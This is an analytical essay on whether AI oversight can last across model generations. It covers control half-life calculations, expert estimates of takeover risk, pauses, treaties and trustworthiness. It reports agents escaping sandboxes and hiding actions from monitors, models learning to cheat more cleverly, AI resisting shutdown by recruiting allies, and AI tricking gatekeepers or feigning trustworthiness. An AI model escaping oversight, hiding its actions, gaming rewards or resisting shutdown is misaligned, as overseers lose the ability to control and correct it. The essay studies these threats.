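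When an open letter called for a pause in 2023, Amodei thought there was no good answer to how developers would use the time. He thought models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control, and he compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. He now thinks current models provide plenty of useful evidence. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, developers would spend the time gained by slowing down on alignment, understanding how models work internally, testing, and running their operations more carefully.

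OpenAI's 11-day training pause in September was a small test of this. The company had teams of agents try to escape its restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened its networks and improved its monitoring before it resumed training, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by only about 6 per cent in 11 days, so OpenAI improved its security considerably with very little delay.

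However, the evidence for this comes mostly from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research reported in October that an earlier review had found further weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

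Short pauses also help some overseers far more than others. A safety team can repair a monitor in 11 days and an evaluator can design new tests in six weeks, but the European Union needed about eight months just to postpone part of its AI Act. Legislatures and courts would benefit only if development stayed slower for years and they started work before the slowdown ended.

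## Whether a balance could last indefinitely

Every new generation of AI models gives overseers another chance to fail, so a long run of success may only mean that they have not failed yet. If the chance of permanent failure in each generation never falls, they will eventually fail, however small that chance is. Control could last indefinitely only if the risk kept shrinking or the race ended.

### Repeated risk

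Suppose that each generation of models carries a chance p of permanent loss of control, and that these risks are independent. The chance that people still have control after n generations is

(1 − p)^n

If developers release two generations a year and p is 10 per cent, the chance of still having control falls to a half after about 3.3 years. If p is 1 per cent, this takes about 34 years. Engels and colleagues call this period the "control half-life". If τ is the time between one risk and the next, then

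half-life = τ × ln(½)/ln(1 − p)

Policy could lengthen τ. Releasing one generation a year instead of two would double the half-life, but only if each generation were no riskier than before. A model that took twice as long to develop might also be twice as big a step, and the risk probably depends more on the size of the steps than on their number.

The risk can also change from one generation to the next. The table shows the chance that people still have control under four patterns of change, assuming two generations a year.

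| Risk in each generation | After 10 years | After 100 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 12% | less than one in a billion | 0 |
| 1% every time | 82% | 13% | 0 |
| 10%, then a half, a third, a quarter of that, and so on | 69% | 55% | 0 |
| 10%, then half the previous risk each time | 81% | 81% | 81% |

People have some chance of keeping control for ever only if future risks add up to a finite total. In the last row, the risks add up to 20 per cent. In the third row, they also shrink, but too slowly, so their total grows without limit. After ten years, a constant 1 per cent risk and a risk that halves each time give almost the same chance of survival. A decade without a disaster would therefore not show which of these risks people faced.

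Keeping pace would therefore not be enough for overseers. In the game between Guards and Houdinis, a Guard with a constant lead over the evading system faces a constant risk. It needs a lead of about 380 Elo points to hold the risk at 10 per cent, and another 120 to 130 points for each halving of the risk. Overseers would have to pull further ahead with every generation, but most of the evidence so far suggests that they are behind.

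### Are the risks independent, and is failure permanent?

The risks are probably not independent. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy, with no risk in any generation, or hard, with a 20 per cent risk in every generation. The first generation's overall risk is 10 per cent, but the chance of keeping control for ever is 50 per cent instead of zero. Ten generations without a loss of control would also be evidence that alignment is easy, raising the probability of that from 50 to 90 per cent.

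But dependence between generations can also make a good record uninformative. If a system can take control only above some level of capability, success with every generation below that level is weak evidence that the first one above it will be safe. Misalignment might also pass from one generation to the next if each helps to build its successor.

The formula counts only permanent losses, and some failures might be recoverable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, lists several ways in which an incident like the attack on Hugging Face could end well even with a much more capable model. The AI might stop once it had collected its reward, or people might notice the problem in time to repair the damage. If people could recover from nine failures in ten, a 10 per cent risk of failure would be a 1 per cent risk of permanent loss, and the half-life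 would be 34 years instead of three.

Christiano, an AI safety researcher, is less confident about recovery. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports his argument that an AI system resisting shutdown could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against each other. The public might not be able to tell whether a government was stopping a dangerous AI or abusing its power. In July, OpenAI began to contain its agents within a day of understanding what they had done. This is mildly reassuring, but those agents were not trying to turn the public against the company.

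### How large is the risk?

Nobody has a reliable way to estimate p. Engels and colleagues call the chance of losing control of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) the "Compton constant". The name comes from a story, probably apocryphal, that the physicist Arthur Compton supported the first nuclear test because he put the chance of igniting the atmosphere below three in 100,000. Estimates of the AI risk vary widely. Engels and colleagues report that the computer scientist Yann LeCun considers it negligible, while Amodei has put it at 10 to 20 per cent.

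Christiano gave several estimates in 2026. He helped invent the method of training on human feedback that made ChatGPT possible, and later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency. He gave the first ones in September, the month he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). He gave others in November, in three lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) and in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026). *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes another estimate, for a broader kind of harm.

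| Source | Event | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, September | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control within one year | All things considered | 4% |
| Statement, September | The same within three years | All things considered | 15% |
| Lectures, November | AI takeover, with no date attached | Developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can | "Something like a coin flip" |
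| Quoted by Wilkins, November | Within one year, misalignment leaves people dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally | Overall | Perhaps 20% |
| Interview, November | AI takeover within one year | Overall | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Interview, November | The same | Developers go at full speed without precautions that would slow them much | Significantly more than 10% |
| Interview, November | Superintelligence within one year | Developers do not slow down | Perhaps a third |

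Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, as people do today. Anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He says he has no quantitative model and no similar past events to count, so his numbers are only his opinion.

Wilkins presents the coin flip as perhaps the best odds available over the next year or so. But Christiano gave no deadline, and he applied the estimate only to the fastest and easiest path, which he hopes developers will avoid. He still considers the risk exceptionally high with realistic policies.

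His September figures also imply that he expected the danger to grow. A steady risk of 4 per cent a year would come to 11.5 per cent over three years, so reaching 15 per cent requires a risk of about 6 per cent in each of the second and third years. A lasting balance needs the yearly risk to shrink instead, though it could still do so later.

It is harder to tell how much his view changed in the autumn. In proportional terms, 4 per cent is already slightly nearer to 10 per cent than to 1. But he told Patel that two recent developments had greatly changed his view of how fast AI could advance: AI's results in mathematics and computer science, and the report by METR and Anthropic on the pace of Anthropic's progress.

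Other experts see much less danger. According to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus expects AI to worsen cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation, but sees no credible near-term scenario in which humanity dies out. He and Christiano disagree less than it seems, because people could lose control of AI without dying out. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly through society, would presumably also put the risk of a sudden takeover far lower.

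### Only one try

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think that nobody would survive the first failure to control an AI strong enough to take over, so engineers could not learn from it as they usually do from disasters. Developers can test their methods only on systems too weak to take over, and the same methods must then work the first time on a system that is strong enough. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot fetch back for repairs.

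On this view, the repeated-risk formula is far too optimistic. The risk would be low for several generations of AI systems, then disaster would be almost certain with the first system capable of taking over.

Christiano answered an earlier version of this argument from Yudkowsky in 2022. He agreed that people have to get the first critical case right, but thought they could still learn something useful from experiments and failures before it. The attack on Hugging Face is a good example of what they might learn from. In his lectures, he argues that it developed almost as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not see people as obstacles and did not aim to take over completely.

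Christiano's distinction seems right, but his own evidence also supports the other side. He reports that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. Developers who fix every failure they see could therefore end up training systems whose failures they no longer see. They can learn more from early failures if the systems that produced them closely resemble the first dangerous one. This is a reason to increase capability in many small steps rather than a few large ones, even though each step counts as another risk in the simple formula.

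### If AI stops improving

The race could end if AI capability levels off. In the earlier example, a one-year pause halved the gap, but the gap widened again once development resumed. If AI stopped improving for good, the gap would shrink almost to nothing. The overseer would then only have to maintain its abilities, not extend them.

A plateau in AI capability would help only if it came at a level overseers can reach, and before anyone loses control. In BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano accepts that progress cannot continue at its present pace indefinitely, but he sees no evidence that it will slow within four years and thinks another ten years of progress is reasonably likely.

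The philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse suggest in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that the largest training runs could use about 10,000 times more computing power before electricity and other limits prevent further growth, probably within a decade. If methods improve in proportion, developers would also get a thousandfold gain in efficiency. Together, these gains would be equivalent to using ten million times as much computing power with today's methods.

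AI that improves its own methods could go further, but it might not. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of photocopiers, which helped Xerox staff develop better photocopiers without causing explosive progress in photocopying. If the first generation of AI researchers doubled the performance of the next, but that generation managed only a 50 per cent improvement, and the gains kept shrinking, progress would soon fade. For rapid progress to continue, each doubling of research effort has to at least double performance. MacAskill and Moorhouse think there is roughly an even chance of this.

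The main objection is that the plateau could be very high. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that language models need very roughly 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a person does, and they doubt that even the human brain is close to the limit of efficiency. The number of systems could also keep rising after their abilities stopped improving, and an overseer who fully understood one model might still be unable to supervise a billion copies of it.

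### If more intelligence stops helping

Oversight could also reach a point where a cleverer system is no better at evading it. For example, someone who knows how to win the counting game described earlier cannot lose after making the right first move, even to a superintelligence. Nuclear deterrence worked similarly, because a country with enough missiles did not need to build more whenever its rival did.

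Engels and colleagues suggest looking for kinds of oversight in which the overseer starts with an advantage and gains more from extra intelligence than the evader does. Debate came closest in their experiments, but their version relied on the two debaters really opposing each other. They warn that advanced systems might collaborate to deceive the judge, which would leave the judge's advantage of little use.

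An ending of this kind requires a check that covers every dangerous action and cannot be bypassed. A system that cannot fool a proof checker might still persuade an employee to switch the checker off. This seems to me the hardest condition to meet, because the counting game has only four possible moves and the real world has many more.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, focuses instead on strengthening defences outside AI companies. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argued for speeding up technologies that favour defence over attack, such as secure software, epidemic protection and better tools for judging information. If few computers had known flaws and new diseases could not spread far, even a very intelligent system would have fewer ways to seize power. People could also protect themselves without handing control of AI to a single authority, which Buterin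 considers dangerous in itself.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to use methods that people do not know are possible, so defenders could not prepare for them. Buterin's best answer is his 2025 response to *AI 2027*, a scenario of an AI takeover. He objected that in the scenario the leading AI becomes vastly more powerful while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they were. If many people have capable AI systems, the attacker has to defeat all of them.

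That answer works only if the defences are in place. Open-source maintainers are already struggling to repair the flaws that AI finds, and replacing the ventilation in a country's buildings takes longer than updating a browser. Buterin has accepted that defenders may need more time. In 2025 he proposed creating the capability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency.

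### If governments limit development for good

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the race by treaty. They would put collections of AI chips under international monitoring, with a threshold as low as eight of the best chips of 2024, and ban publishing research into more powerful methods. Countries would have to be willing to use force to uphold the treaty.

A permanent limit needs governments to keep enforcing it while better methods make dangerous systems cheaper to build. The treaty that sets the limit could also collapse in any year. If the chance of collapse were 2 per cent each year, the treaty would have an even chance of lasting about 34 years, slightly longer than the 30 years the ABM Treaty lasted.

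However, the collapse of a treaty is usually easier to survive than a loss of control. The race would restart, but governments could negotiate again. Yudkowsky and Soares do not need the ban to be permanent. They have suggested using the time to enhance human intelligence, so that more capable people could attempt the alignment problem later. That would be slow and uncertain, and it would raise ethical problems, but it gives the ban a purpose beyond delay.

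### If AI systems become trustworthy

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished between controlling what an AI can do and choosing its goals, and he thought that the contest would have to be settled by the second. An EA Forum entry on the first approach, capability control, lists confining the system, giving it incentives, limiting its abilities and setting tripwires that shut it down. Most of what this report calls oversight is capability control.

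*Superintelligence 20*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's book, gives his view that capability control is a short-term measure and that people will eventually have to select an AI's motives.

He was blunter in remarks quoted in Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015). He accepted that limits on an AI could be useful early in its development, but did not expect them to contain a superintelligence even briefly, because it might trick its human gatekeepers into releasing it. Overseers can reply that AI systems can now assist or replace human gatekeepers. But this helps only if people can trust those systems, which again raises the question of their motives.

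Timing makes the problem harder. An unintelligent system may be unable to represent human values, and a superintelligent one may resist changes to its values, so developers have to instill human values at some stage in between.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis thought Bostrom had exaggerated the difficulty of making an AI act morally. An AI that could manipulate people would need a good understanding of what they consider moral, so Davis saw no great technical obstacle to making it follow that morality. He suggested telling it not to do anything that a chosen group of admirable dead people would have seriously disapproved of. He specified dead people so that the AI could not manipulate them, but a member of the reading group replied that it could rewrite their biographies.

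Davis was right that getting an AI system to understand human values would be easier than getting it to act on them. Today's language models can describe most moral views quite well, but a confidence trickster can also understand what people think is right and still deceive them. Developers still have to make a system act on what it understands. Christiano argues that they currently train agents to maximize reward, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. According to Patel's summary of their interview, Christiano gives no single current approach more than a 50% chance of controlling superintelligence. He hopes that AI systems will find a solution as they improve.

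If AI systems were trustworthy, each could help make its successor more trustworthy. Each generation would then be safer than the last, and the risk could shrink as a lasting balance requires. The best objection is that nobody could be sure this was happening, because a system that was only pretending to be trustworthy would produce the same results. The systems would also have to deserve the public's trust. Otherwise, people could still lose their influence through gradual disempowerment, or to whoever gave the systems their instructions.

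### A century in a decade

The risk can fall with each generation only if institutions learn between generations. MacAskill and Moorhouse think institutions may have very little time to learn. They expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

To show what this would mean, they imagine everything from 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The United States drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after starting the Manhattan Project, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier.

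People and institutions would not speed up with the technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the effect to everyone being awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Their example is the US drug regulator, which must announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days in advance. This may help to explain why the regulator took almost a month to hold a key meeting on a Covid vaccine after the trial results came out. If technology moved ten times as fast, it would advance as much during 15 days' notice as it does in five months now.

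MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the idea that people need only solve alignment and can leave the rest to a superintelligence. They argue that some dangers will arrive before it does, and that agreements to share power may be possible only before then, while nobody knows who will have the most to lose. They recommend preparing institutions now, building AI tools that improve collective decisions, and removing rules that needlessly prevent governments from using AI.

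Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that none of this matters if alignment fails. That is true, but institutions have to decide when a system is too dangerous to build, and better institutions are more likely to decide correctly. A stronger objection is that the compression may not happen. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, far short of a tenfold increase, and MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that slow or expensive experiments will hold back fields such as drug development.

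### A balance that buys time

A lasting balance would need overseers to succeed against every future generation of AI, while a temporary one only has to hold until something else removes the need to keep pace. If each generation carried a 1 per cent risk of people losing control, they would have a 90 per cent chance of keeping it through ten generations. At a 10 per cent risk, that chance would fall to 35 per cent, so even a temporary balance could be too risky.

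Most of these writers want a temporary balance. Bostrom wanted capability control to last until developers could choose an AI's motives, and Yudkowsky and Soares want a ban to last until people are better able to solve the problem. Buterin comes closest to proposing a lasting balance, in which many people and institutions can defend themselves and nobody has to win, though he would also like an emergency brake.

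Buying time is useful only if people agree on what it is for. Without a test for when to resume development, a pause may end because a company needs revenue or a government changes, not because anyone has solved the problem. The test would also have to be hard for an untrustworthy system to pass, and nobody has such a test yet.

Christiano's immediate proposal is more modest. According to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), he wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which he thinks would take months, possibly 6 to 12. He admits that few people share this view. He argues that intruders with very little skill have recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, so if a developer built a dangerous model and then stopped to make it safe, someone could steal the model or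 the methods behind it and continue the work. Mowshowitz thinks people worry too much about rivals overtaking a developer that pauses, but he agrees about theft.
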